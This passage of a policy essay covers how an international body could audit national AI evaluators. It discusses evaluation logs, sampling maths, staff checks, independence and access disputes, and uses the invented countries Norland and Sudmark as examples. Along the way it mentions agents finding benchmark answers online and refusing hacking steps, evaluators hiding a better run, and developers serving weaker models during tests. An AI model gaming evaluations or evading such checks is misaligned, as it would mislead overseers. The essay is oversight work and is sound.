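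Countries generally do better at passing laws than at getting results from them. The 76 per cent figure that Trager and colleagues cite for 2022 measures only technical compliance. In the same review, FATF reported that many countries still struggled to prosecute large cross-border cases and to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. Part of that gap is delay, since a parliament can pass a law in months but a police force needs years to train financial investigators. But a country can also leave the gap open as long as others judge it by its laws.

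An AI auditor should copy FATF's split between technical compliance and effectiveness. Norland and Sudmark, the two invented countries whose institutes both wrongly cleared a model, would get top marks for technical compliance, and in a single combined score those marks would partly offset the bad testing. An AI auditor would find effectiveness harder to rate than FATF does, because FATF can at least count convictions. If a national evaluator has never called a model dangerous, its tests may be weak or it may have seen only harmless models, so the auditor would have to look for evidence in the tests themselves.

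Public documents contain little of that evidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using only public information up to the end of August 2026. The writing group, mostly from Chinese institutions, used 22 indicators in six dimensions, covering areas such as laws, evaluation and incident reporting. Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and worse on technical evaluation and verification. At most seven countries (fewer than 30 per cent) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

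The pattern resembles FATF's, but the group could only look for published arrangements. It warns readers not to treat the results as a judgment or ranking of any country. The warning is sensible because someone reading only public documents can't distinguish a country that tests badly from one that tests in secret. They can't tell, for example, how good the American centre's unpublished work is. Norland could publish everything and do well in such a review.

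### What the file would contain

The auditor would therefore need each evaluator's internal records. No international body collects these records today, but the practices of ICAO and FATF and the guidance for AI evaluators suggest which ones an auditor should collect.

| Document | What its existence shows | What the auditor can learn by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and access agreements | The evaluator may test the model | How much time and access it had, and what the developer refused |
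| Test protocol with danger threshold | The team planned the test | Whether anyone changed the tasks or threshold after seeing scores |
| Evaluation report | The evaluator reached a verdict | Whether the verdict goes further than the evidence |
| List of all settings tried, including rejected ones | The team did some elicitation | Whether a rejected setting gave a higher score than the reported one |
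| Full evaluation logs | The team ran the tests | Whether the tools worked, and whether the model tried and played fair |
| Drafts, comments and minutes on the verdict | Someone approved it | Whether someone overruled the testers, and why |

An auditor could pair its questions as ICAO does. It would first ask whether the institute has a written rule for setting computing budgets, then choose five past evaluations and check whether the budgets in the logs followed the rule. Norland would pass both checks if its rule allowed a very low limit, so the auditor would also have to judge whether the rule is adequate.

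Canada's industry department, ISED, has published the fullest list of what an evaluator should disclose. Much of it covers scoring, including the formula or code used, the version and prompt of any language model that graded answers, and the instructions for human graders. ISED also wants the evaluator to state who or what the test represents. A test of what an ordinary user would get from a single question provides little evidence of what a malicious user could get by rephrasing it hundreds of times. If the tasks are too dangerous to share, the evaluator should explain how it wrote and validated them, perhaps with invented examples.

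ISED separates what the public, trusted bodies and the developer should see, and an international auditor would presumably count as a trusted body. But its list describes a report to readers and doesn't include the minutes of the meeting at which a deputy minister preferred the "standard configuration". The auditor would have to add those to the list.

ISED also refers evaluators to a report template from the American centre. If every country used the same template, an auditor could compare reports quickly and notice an empty field, such as one for rejected settings. But ISED warns that templates must stay flexible and that an overly rigid approach could encourage gaming. Sudmark's staff could complete every field truthfully and still report the lower score. The template can help the auditor find material in the file, but the auditor should still check the logs.

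### What a reader finds in the logs

Reading a test log takes much longer than checking that it exists, but it can change what a score means. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from hundreds of logs and from reports by several testing bodies, including the British and American institutes. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A bug in one of METR's scoring programs led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 per cent. Other errors made models look better than they were, such as when agents in hacking tests found the answers in online blogs.

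Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test in which an agent handles simulated passengers. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. They then had language models judge whether each failure was the model's fault, and checked the results by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had flaws. Nine had a "correct" answer that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the flawed tasks were removed, the average share of tasks that a model solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent across 13 models.

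The size of that jump may be inflated, because the search started from tasks that models failed, and removing those will raise almost any average. Still, people checked each flaw, and Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already found many of the same ones. If half the tasks in a well-known public test can be faulty, a national evaluator's private tests, which far fewer people have examined, may well have similar problems.

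Refusals are a common reason for low scores in dangerous-capability tests. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), describes a test in which agents attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each and scored surprisingly low. The team, which included staff from the British and American institutes, read the logs of failed attempts and found that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The scoring program had counted these attempts as failures, just as it would if the model didn't know how to hack.

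A keyword search for words such as "sorry" caught only a few of the refusals, because models refused in many different ways. The team then had a language model sort the logs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The model's labels matched a researcher's on 99 per cent of 400 logs. That researcher was also building the tool, so this was not an independent check. Other problems will probably be harder to detect, because refusals are relatively easy to recognise.

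At Norland, the auditor wouldn't need any of this machinery. Reading a handful of failed attempts would be enough to notice the cut-off outputs.

### How many logs to read

A person can't read every log, because some evaluations use 100 million to a billion tokens per task, according to Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They calculated that a human reader who finds no instance of a flaw in a sample of about 75 logs can rule out its presence in 5 per cent or more of all the logs. An automated scanner, which is a language model instructed to find a particular flaw, needs a sample of about 120.

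Both numbers follow from a short calculation. Suppose a share r of the logs contains a flaw and the reader notices a share s of the flaws in front of them. The chance of reading n random logs and noticing nothing is

(1 − r × s)ⁿ

For r = 0.05 and a human who catches 80 per cent of flaws, this is 0.96⁷⁵, or just under 5 per cent. For a scanner that catches half, it is 0.975¹²⁰, also just under 5 per cent. The calculation assumes the logs are independent. Logs of several attempts at the same task are not, so an auditor should spread its sample over many tasks.

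Real scanners can be much worse than that. Mohl and colleagues tested scanners for four kinds of flaw against human reviewers:

- the model could get at the answer without doing the task;
- it could guess the answer;
- its tools failed for reasons unrelated to its ability;
- the instructions left the required form of the answer unclear.

A scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught 93 per cent of the human-confirmed cases of guessing and 74 per cent of the human-confirmed cases of broken tools. A scanner based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17 per cent of the broken-tool cases. By the same formula, a scanner that catches 17 per cent of flaws would have to check about 350 logs instead of 120.

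When the team counted a flag from either scanner, it caught 78 per cent of the tool failures, but by the paper's accuracy figures roughly six out of seven flags were false alarms. Many of these occurred because the scanners lacked context. In one benchmark, the agents were supposed to install the software packages themselves, and the scanners reported the missing packages as a fault. Auditors who don't know how a country designed its tests would make the same mistake, so they need the task designs as well as the logs.

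The human grades are also weaker evidence than they look, because reviewers could see the scanner's output while they graded the final test set, which probably biased their grades towards it. Mohl and colleagues accept that the humans may have missed some flaws too. Some cases had no clear right answer. One agent broke into a program with a secret key that it apparently remembered from its training data, and the scanners and the human grader all gave uncertain verdicts on whether this was a flaw in the test or a fair use of public knowledge. A government that disliked an auditor's finding could dispute many cases of this kind.

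Kirgis and colleagues anticipate the objection that scanners bring the problems of automated testing into the review of the logs. They reply that a model can be bad at a long task but good at spotting a particular behaviour in the log. That seems right for refusals and guessing, but the results of Mohl and colleagues are much less encouraging for broken tools, which matter a great deal in a capability test. An auditor could use scanners to decide which logs a person reads first, and should also have people read some of the logs that the scanners did not flag.

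The auditor should also choose some logs deliberately. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a token limit or a tool error, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Random sampling is still necessary because it lets the auditor estimate how common a flaw is, and an evaluator can't prepare for it by cleaning up the obvious cases.

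### What is missing from the logs

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws its sample from all the runs. If Sudmark leaves out the folder with its better run, the auditor will not find the 27 successes, even if it carefully reads every remaining log.

Records can also go missing through routine data cleaning. Dubois and colleagues, for example, removed empty and incomplete runs when they prepared their database. But a run may be incomplete because the agent reached a time limit, or because it crashed the test machine while doing something alarming. An auditor should ask for the original archive, or at least a list of what the team removed and why.

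Even an honest evaluator may not have the whole record. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions can come partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's provider. An institute that tests a model through the same connection as ordinary customers may not see the provider's instructions. Mohl and colleagues also point out that their scanners can't detect errors in the scoring program or the test machine that leave no trace in the log.

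The auditor could partly guard against missing records by comparing the number of tokens in the logs with the number the institute used, which the developer's servers record. If the institute handed over only its first run, the two weeks of elicitation at Sudmark would leave a large difference between the totals. But a developer that wants a lenient verdict has little reason to help with this check. The auditor could also have evaluators deposit a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code computed from its contents, as soon as the run ends. If someone later changed the log, it would no longer match the code.

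Test records cover only the tests that were run. If an institute tests for hacking but never for help with biological weapons, the auditor can see the omission only by comparing the file with a list of required tests. The records also can't show whether more effort would have changed a result. The logs show that Norland's model reached its step limit, but someone has to run the test again to find out what it would have done with more steps.

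### Audit cycles and model releases

ICAO used to audit states in fixed cycles, the last of which took six years and ended in 2010, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*. Since moving to continuous monitoring, it has chosen states by risk, looking at traffic, accidents, earlier results and changes in the aviation authority, as its budget allows. It has a special short audit for states that have gone five years without an audit or validation, so such gaps evidently still occur. FATF's previous round of evaluations took about a decade, and the round that began in 2024 is meant to take six years.

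An institute that tested one model a month would issue 72 verdicts in six years. Developers release models so quickly that even research on testing falls behind. Kirgis and colleagues' May 2026 paper covers GPT-5.2, and Mohl and colleagues' July paper uses GPT-5.4, but by the end of July AISI was already running agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. A national evaluator can change just as quickly, as the American centre did when it lost permission to publish.

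The questions would also become outdated. ICAO published its current list in autumn 2024 and began to use most of it after July 2025. ICAO says it gives each state at least six months to prepare and has applied the new questions on safety management only since August 2026. That pace suits aviation authorities, whose work changes slowly. Questions written in autumn 2024, when the British and American institutes were testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would probably not have covered the live monitoring that AISI's hacking test lacked in July 2026.

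ICAO has a faster procedure for a "significant safety concern", which arises when a state lets an operator continue even though the operator doesn't meet minimum requirements and is an immediate risk. A committee has 15 days to confirm the concern, and the state then has 15 days to respond. ICAO informs other states if the response isn't good enough, and publishes the concern on its public website if it is still unresolved after 90 days. This is quick for aviation, but the first two steps alone can take 30 days, as long as the longest early access the American government gets under the 2026 executive order.

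An AI auditor would do better to collect files continuously. Each evaluator could deposit its protocol, settings and logs within days of a verdict, and the auditor could pick a few evaluations at random to read closely. It could add others after an incident or a change in the evaluator's leadership or mandate. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) already treats a significant change in the oversight body as a reason to demand information.

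In most cases the model would be on the market before the review was finished. A finding could still lead the evaluator to correct its settings for the next model. In the EU, the Commission could also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the current model, but nobody could recall downloaded copies if the developer had released the weights publicly.

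## Checking staff, resources and independence

A faulty test in the files may be an isolated mistake or the institute's normal practice. To find out which, the auditor has to look at who does the testing, how much time and money they get, and who could punish them for an unwelcome verdict.

### Authorising people for particular tasks

Testing laboratories in many fields follow ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence and impartiality. An accreditation body checks a laboratory against the standard and accredits it for particular tests, such as measuring lead in drinking water.

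Under the 2017 edition, competence is specific to a person and a task. The laboratory must document the education, training, knowledge, skills and experience that each job requires, and select, train and supervise people accordingly. It must then authorise them for specific activities, including developing or changing a method, analysing results, giving an opinion on what they mean, and approving a report. A chemist may be authorised to run the lead test but not to change it or sign off the result. The laboratory must continue to monitor people after authorising them, and keep records of all this.

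ISO wrote the standard with physical laboratories in mind, but an AI auditor could borrow the approach almost unchanged. Applied to the main specialists in a national evaluator, it might look like this:

| Specialist | Work that needs authorisation | How to check the person |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation engineer | Choosing tools, prompts and budgets; declaring that more effort would not raise the score | Give them an agent with hidden faults to find |
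| Cybersecurity expert | Building simulated networks; judging how serious a partial attack is | Have them look for an unintended shortcut in a colleague's task |
| Biologist | Writing and marking questions; judging whether a plan would work in a laboratory | Have them mark answers that other experts have already marked, without seeing those marks |
| Statistician | Choosing the number of tasks; calculating uncertainty; checking the wording of the conclusion | Give them results with five attempts per task and see whether they treat the attempts as independent |

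Who has the authority to declare elicitation finished probably matters most. At Norland, the fictional institute whose software cut off long outputs, everyone could have followed the manual correctly without anyone being responsible for confirming that the model had a fair chance to complete the tasks.

These authorisations would have to expire quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest hacking test so far. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, and AISI said models beat the test the first time it was used, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). If experienced testers can be surprised like this, a skills check passed two years ago is weak evidence that an engineer is still qualified.

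### Why a practical examination beats a CV

An auditor can verify degrees and years of experience in an afternoon, but most degrees don't cover elicitation because it is too new. Xander Davies was 25 when he led the AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May 2026. A rule that team leaders need ten years' experience would have excluded him. His team took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips. A computer security professor with a far better CV who has never worked with AI agents might still miss Norland's cut-off outputs.

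Headcounts can also mislead, because an office can double in size without adding anyone who can run a hacking test. The European Commission has put the staff of its AI Office at more than 125, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists.

In a practical examination, the auditor would watch what the staff can do. It could give them an evaluation of an older model with ten planted faults, such as a command line that cuts off text, a marking scheme that rejects correct answers, and a solution file left on the test machine. If a team finds each fault with probability p, and the pass mark is eight out of ten, its chance of passing is

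P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

A strong team that finds 90 per cent of faults would pass 93 per cent of the time, while a weak team that finds half of them would pass about 5 per cent of the time. With five faults and a pass mark of four, the weak team's chance rises to 19 per cent, so a short examination is much easier to pass by luck. The calculation assumes that all the faults are equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't help with the next, which won't be quite true.

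The auditor should choose the candidates from the people who signed recent evaluations, because otherwise the institute will send its two best engineers. Even then, the examination covers only faults that the auditor thought to plant. It also wouldn't reveal that Sudmark, the hypothetical country, hid its own high score, because Sudmark's engineers would pass easily.

### Staff and money

The Indian Express reported that AISI had roughly 100 employees in May and £360 million in government funding. *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek news report from reporter.gr, puts its annual budget at about £66 million and says the government allotted it £240 million in 2025. The two totals may cover different periods, so the annual figure is better for comparisons.

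The American centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year. According to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, this is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, which roughly fits the Greek figure. AISI pays staff below the senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 51 people and leave nothing for computing.

A hundred salaries at that top rate would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of AISI's £66 million budget. The rest presumably goes on computing, research grants and other costs, and the auditor would want to know how much of it pays for testing models before release.

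Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar institutes, but they are hard to compare because their budgets often also cover research and policy work. In 2024, Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, an average of C$10 million a year, which is far less than Britain spends.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) made a rough estimate of how many people a public body would need to audit AI. They scaled the auditing staff of American regulators in other industries to an AI industry with revenue of $25 billion. The estimate was 600 to 900 people based on aviation, 100 to 200 based on medical devices, and fewer than 30 based on accounting. They concluded that a public body in a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of people if AI is about as risky and concentrated as the industries that governments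 audit most closely.

The range is so wide that it's hard to fault an institute for missing a particular number. The highest estimate, 1,250 to 2,000, is based on cybersecurity at nuclear plants. The regulator had only 40 people on that work, so nearly all of the estimate comes from scaling. Stein and colleagues call their figures initial approximations and acknowledge that an industry's revenue may not track its need for audits.

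Their estimate of the work in a single test is more useful to an auditor. They assume collecting evidence on one threat may take up to a dozen people. AISI works on hacking, chemical weapons, biological weapons and the manipulation of people. If each threat took a dozen people, testing one model would occupy 48, and testing two in the same month would occupy almost the whole institute. The auditor could compare this calculation with staff timesheets to see which tests the institute had to shorten.

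### Who could put pressure on the testers

ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to keep looking for risks to its impartiality, including those from its owners, managers, staff, finances and contracts, and to show how it removes or reduces them. An auditor could ask a national evaluator for a list of the same kinds of risks and compare it with what has happened there.

An auditor can start with how the evaluator is funded. A government can punish a harsh verdict by cutting next year's budget, so multi-year funding protects the evaluator better than annual funding. By August, OpenAI had asked American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer may have good reasons to want a competent evaluator, but the auditor should check that the evaluator's money and computing don't depend on that developer's goodwill.

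Control over appointments can be just as powerful. The American government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Neither report links a departure to a test result. But a director who can be fired within a week has a reason to avoid displeasing the government, and a fixed term with published grounds for dismissal would reduce that pressure.

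It also matters who gives the director instructions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official in the report relayed by CNA. Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director* reports that Cairncross lost his own job as National Cyber Director in November. An auditor who relied on an official organisation chart would have missed much of this.

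AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it isn't independent of ministers either. The British government currently has little to gain from a lenient verdict because Britain has no major developer of its own. But a minister told the House of Lords in June that the government is putting £500 million directly into British AI firms (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If one of those firms built a frontier model, the government would be testing a company that it partly owned or had funded.

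Secondments and job moves put pressure on individual evaluators. Someone seconded from a developer may still draw a salary from it and expect to return. The auditor should ask who pays each secondee, which models they worked on, and whether they helped write a verdict on their employer. For people who leave, it could compare the date of their last evaluation with the date they started discussing the new job. An engineer who clears a company's model in March and joins the company in June has at least an apparent conflict of interest.

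Staff moves to industry are weak evidence of capture on their own, because people with these skills have few other places to work. Some of AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages and described their time there as a "tour of duty", which implies that they expect to leave. Barring staff from industry for two years after they leave would protect the institute's verdicts but might put off the people it most needs. Barring them from working on a future employer's models once job talks begin would put off far fewer people.

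Rules on shareholdings are easier to check. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so he gave up a large potential gain to remove the conflict. The auditor would want to know whether the rules also cover engineers, who may hold shares in a former employer, and when each person has to sell.

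Institutes can have ties to developers too. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and tests models from DeepMind's parent company. The agreement may improve AISI's tests, but it also gives its staff a reason to stay on good terms with the company. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) invites developers to work with the institute on best practice and says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. An auditor could ask whether the people who run the joint research also approve the verdicts.

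Britain and the US also differ sharply on control over publication. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, but it shares a lot of its other research only with certain agencies and companies. In August, Congress began to ask why the American centre had stopped publishing. Dangerous details are a good reason for secrecy, so the auditor should look for a written rule on who can delay a report, for how long and on what grounds. It could then compare the date of each final draft with the date of publication.

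Openness to parliament also matters here. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. He added that the proposed date fell when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). An evaluator that keeps much of its work private has all the more reason to answer to parliament, though the delay may just reflect poor diary management.

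### Access as a favour

An evaluator without a legal right to a model has to stay on good terms with the model's developer. Even if the developer makes no threats, the testers know that a harsh report might get them four days with the next model instead of fourteen, or a version with the safeguards still on. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could free AISI from this dependence.

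American access also rests on agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the centre announced deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the American government has other ways to apply pressure. In June it asked OpenAI to stagger a release, two weeks after sending Anthropic an export control directive. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* (2026) says cooperation in this period didn't seem all that voluntary. By August, sources were telling CNBC that the government decided which organisations got early access to frontier models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The White House said participation was voluntary.

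Pre-deployment evaluations are called "voluntary" in both Britain and the US, but a developer risks some bad publicity if it refuses Britain and trouble with the government that controls its exports if it refuses the US.

### Britain's access in September and October 2026

AISI's access looked secure in the spring. It was the only government body outside the US to receive Mythos for testing in April, and in June a minister told the Lords that it had received both Mythos and Fable before release.

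In early September, Anthropic withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this only as reported, but AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed it in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had the model. He added that AISI still had early access to other leading models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

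On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the administration wanted to ensure US systems were secure before American partners got the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately. The evidence for the request is fairly strong, but it comes from unnamed officials.

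The effect of the request is less clear. Mint suggests that Anthropic followed it by withholding Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic had done that before Politico's story appeared, and the date of the request isn't public. The two companies had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to test the companies' new models, but attributed this to the same reports.

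The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in the Straits Times, says that neither the president's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on the record that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement didn't establish that those two had resumed. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said he was confident about future testing, but that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

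Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that access returned after 17 days. That is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so the figure probably reflects when the press reported the events rather than how long the interruption lasted. On 1 December, AISI published its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which it had tested without the usual safeguards. It therefore has good access to at least one of the two companies again, although the results don't show whether it received GPT-6.2 Astra before release. AISI plans to run the same test on other companies' models.

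An auditor who checked only AISI's staff and budget would have found nothing wrong in late September. A British law giving AISI a right of access would have helped against a reluctant company, but might not have helped here. If Washington forbade a company to share a model, the company would have to break one country's rules or stay out of the British market. The auditor should ask which foreign governments could stop an evaluator's work, and record each model the evaluator asked for and didn't get.

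### Public or private evaluators

A government could also pay private firms to test models. Stein and colleagues looked at nine auditing regimes, mostly American, to work out when public bodies do the auditing themselves. In aviation, public bodies help write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the auditors.

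Stein and colleagues propose three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first asks how critical the audit is, meaning how severe and uncertain the risks are, how sensitive the information is, and how costly it is to verify a company's claims. It then asks who has, or could build, the staff, skill and access to do the work efficiently. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits. A private auditor is usually more flexible, but one that a company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient to get hired again.

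They conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in the most dangerous tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could check companies' management and security and run standard benchmarks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest something similar for Britain, where AISI would help set requirements for private evaluators, and UKAS, the national accreditation service, would certify the firms that met them.

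The argument is sensible, but Stein and colleagues looked at who audits in nine regimes and didn't measure how well any of them worked. Governments may have taken over aviation audits because of history or politics. The paper also treats independence mainly as independence from the company. For an international auditor, public ownership removes that conflict of interest but can add one with the government. Sudmark's institute is public and takes no money from the developer, but it still gave in to a deputy minister.

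A mixed system, in which a private firm and a public institute test the same model separately, would give the auditor two sets of results to compare. A minister who wanted to influence the findings would have to put pressure on both. But the firm would need a contract that the minister couldn't quietly end, and the auditor would also have to check the firm's other clients for conflicts of interest.

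### Can an evaluator do without industry?

Strict independence can exclude needed expertise, because the people who know most about drawing out a model's abilities often learned it at the companies that build the models. AISI recruits from tech companies as well as from universities and intelligence agencies. An institute that refused everyone with industry ties might lack this expertise and produce reports that are honest but inadequate, like Norland's. Stein and colleagues even suggest that some evaluations could use a joint team of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior representatives of the developer.

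The developer's engineers can explain how to run a model without having any say in the verdict. A former employee could work on elicitation while someone with no link to the company decides when that work is finished and signs the report. If the former employee did less than they could, the second person might notice untried settings in the logs, but only if they were skilled enough to know what was missing, so it is risky to give the independent post to a generalist.

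An evaluator can also build skill without any developer's permission by practising on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A new institute could learn most of the skills it needs on these models, including how to study a model's internals, which closed developers rarely allow. It would still need developers' help with the newest models, whose tools and settings may differ. An auditor could use the practical examination to check how much the institute had learned from this practice.

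## Witnessing a test while it is run

A practical examination shows whether the staff can find planted faults, but not how they work on a real model with a deadline and a minister waiting for the results. To see that, the auditor has to watch the national evaluator run a test, which is called a witnessed test. Several older industries depend on this method, with mixed results.

### How other fields watch inspectors at work

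ISO/IEC 17011 is the international standard for accreditation bodies, which approve laboratories, certifiers and inspection firms. An accreditation body watches these organisations do the work it approves them for. It chooses which activities and people to watch, mainly by risk, and must visit at least every two years. Its assessor might follow a certifier's auditor round a factory, stay out of the conversation, and ask questions afterwards. Under the standard, each accreditation body decides how to grade the faults it finds, and many distinguish major faults, which cast doubt on results, from minor ones.

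Medicines regulation is a closer match, because its observers watch government inspectors. In the EU's Joint Audit Programme, inspectors from other member states audit a country's medicines inspectorate. They read its laws and procedures, then accompany its inspectors to a factory. The auditors and the host normally agree on the factory in advance, and the host's inspectors lead the visit. The auditors use a checklist of 78 indicators, ranked by importance from "critical" downwards. PIC/S, a worldwide network of more than 50 medicines inspectorates, also observes inspections when it assesses applicants. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied in 2005 and joined in 2011.

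The EU and the US also have a mutual recognition agreement under which each accepts the other's factory inspections. The first version, from 1998, never came fully into use because the FDA didn't finish assessing the European inspectorates. From 2014 FDA staff went along on Joint Audit Programme audits, and between November 2017 and July 2019 the FDA recognised all 28 countries then in the EU. For veterinary medicines, it had recognised 16 of the 27 member countries by May 2023.

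All 28 inspectorates passed, but this doesn't prove that the FDA was lenient, because they had already been through European audits and had time to correct their faults. The pass rate is also weak evidence of how well observers would catch a bad inspectorate, and there is no known public tally of the faults the observers found.

Announced visits failed to catch fraud at PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone it had no permission to use. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, according to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. PIP hid the evidence beforehand. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

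The EU then tightened its control of such certifiers, which it calls notified bodies. When a national authority assesses one, a joint team now takes part, with one expert from the European Commission and two from other member states. The Commission and a group of national authorities appoint these experts together. The team and the host authority try to agree on the findings. Authorities must also watch the certifier's staff at work in a manufacturer's factory, and certifiers must visit factories unannounced at least once every five years.

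The number of notified bodies for devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 in 2017. Part of the drop came from bodies that merged or left because of the stricter rules. But some lost all or part of their permission, which is better evidence that the check works than a perfect pass rate would be.

### Registering the protocol

No international auditor is known to have witnessed a national AI evaluation, so the procedure that follows is a proposal built from these examples.

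Witnessing would begin before the developer hands over the model, when the evaluator preregisters the test by filing a dated protocol with the auditor. The protocol would include the tasks, the danger threshold, the computing budget, the scoring method and the name of the person who will sign the verdict.

Elicitation is harder to register because the team can't know in advance which prompts and tools will suit a new model. The team can register a stopping rule instead. For example, it might promise to keep trying new settings until three changes in a row each add less than two percentage points on the tuning tasks. It can also promise to report the setting that did best on those tasks. An observer could compare what the team did with the record of changes the team should keep under the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

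The promise to report the best setting would have exposed the problem in Sudmark's test, but not necessarily the one in Norland's, because Norland could have registered its low step limit in good faith. The auditor therefore has to read the protocol critically and raise any objections before the test starts, while the protocol can still be changed.

### Confirming which model is on the other end

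An evaluator usually reaches the model through the developer's servers and can't see what runs on them. The developer could serve a weaker version during the test, by mistake or on purpose, and the replies would still look competent.

Cryptography may eventually solve part of this problem. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the internal parameters that determine its answers, and then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

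According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one high-end graphics processor can prove about 110 tokens per second, and checking a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds. Proving takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much processor time as ordinary use. At that speed, one processor would need more than five days to prove a hacking attempt of 50 million tokens.

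The auditor wouldn't need a proof for everything. It could wait until the test was over and then demand proofs for 30 replies chosen at random. If the developer had substituted another model for a tenth of the replies, the chance of missing every substitution would be

(1 − 0.1)³⁰ ≈ 0.04

But the prototype can't yet do this for the tests that matter most. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026), far fewer than an agent needs for a long hacking task. It also covers a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers. Ordinary services use floating-point arithmetic, which can give different answers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies fully matched the whole-number version. An honest developer would therefore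 have to serve the whole-number version for the test.

Even a perfect proof would show only that the tested replies came from the fingerprinted weights. The developer could still release different weights, so the auditor would have to repeat the check on the public service.

A cruder method, available now, is for the evaluator to run the same few hundred questions with the same settings during the test and again after release. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator investigates. This would reveal if the developer had supplied a much smaller model for the test. It would probably miss a model altered only to make it worse at writing attack software, unless the questions covered that skill.

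### The days of the test

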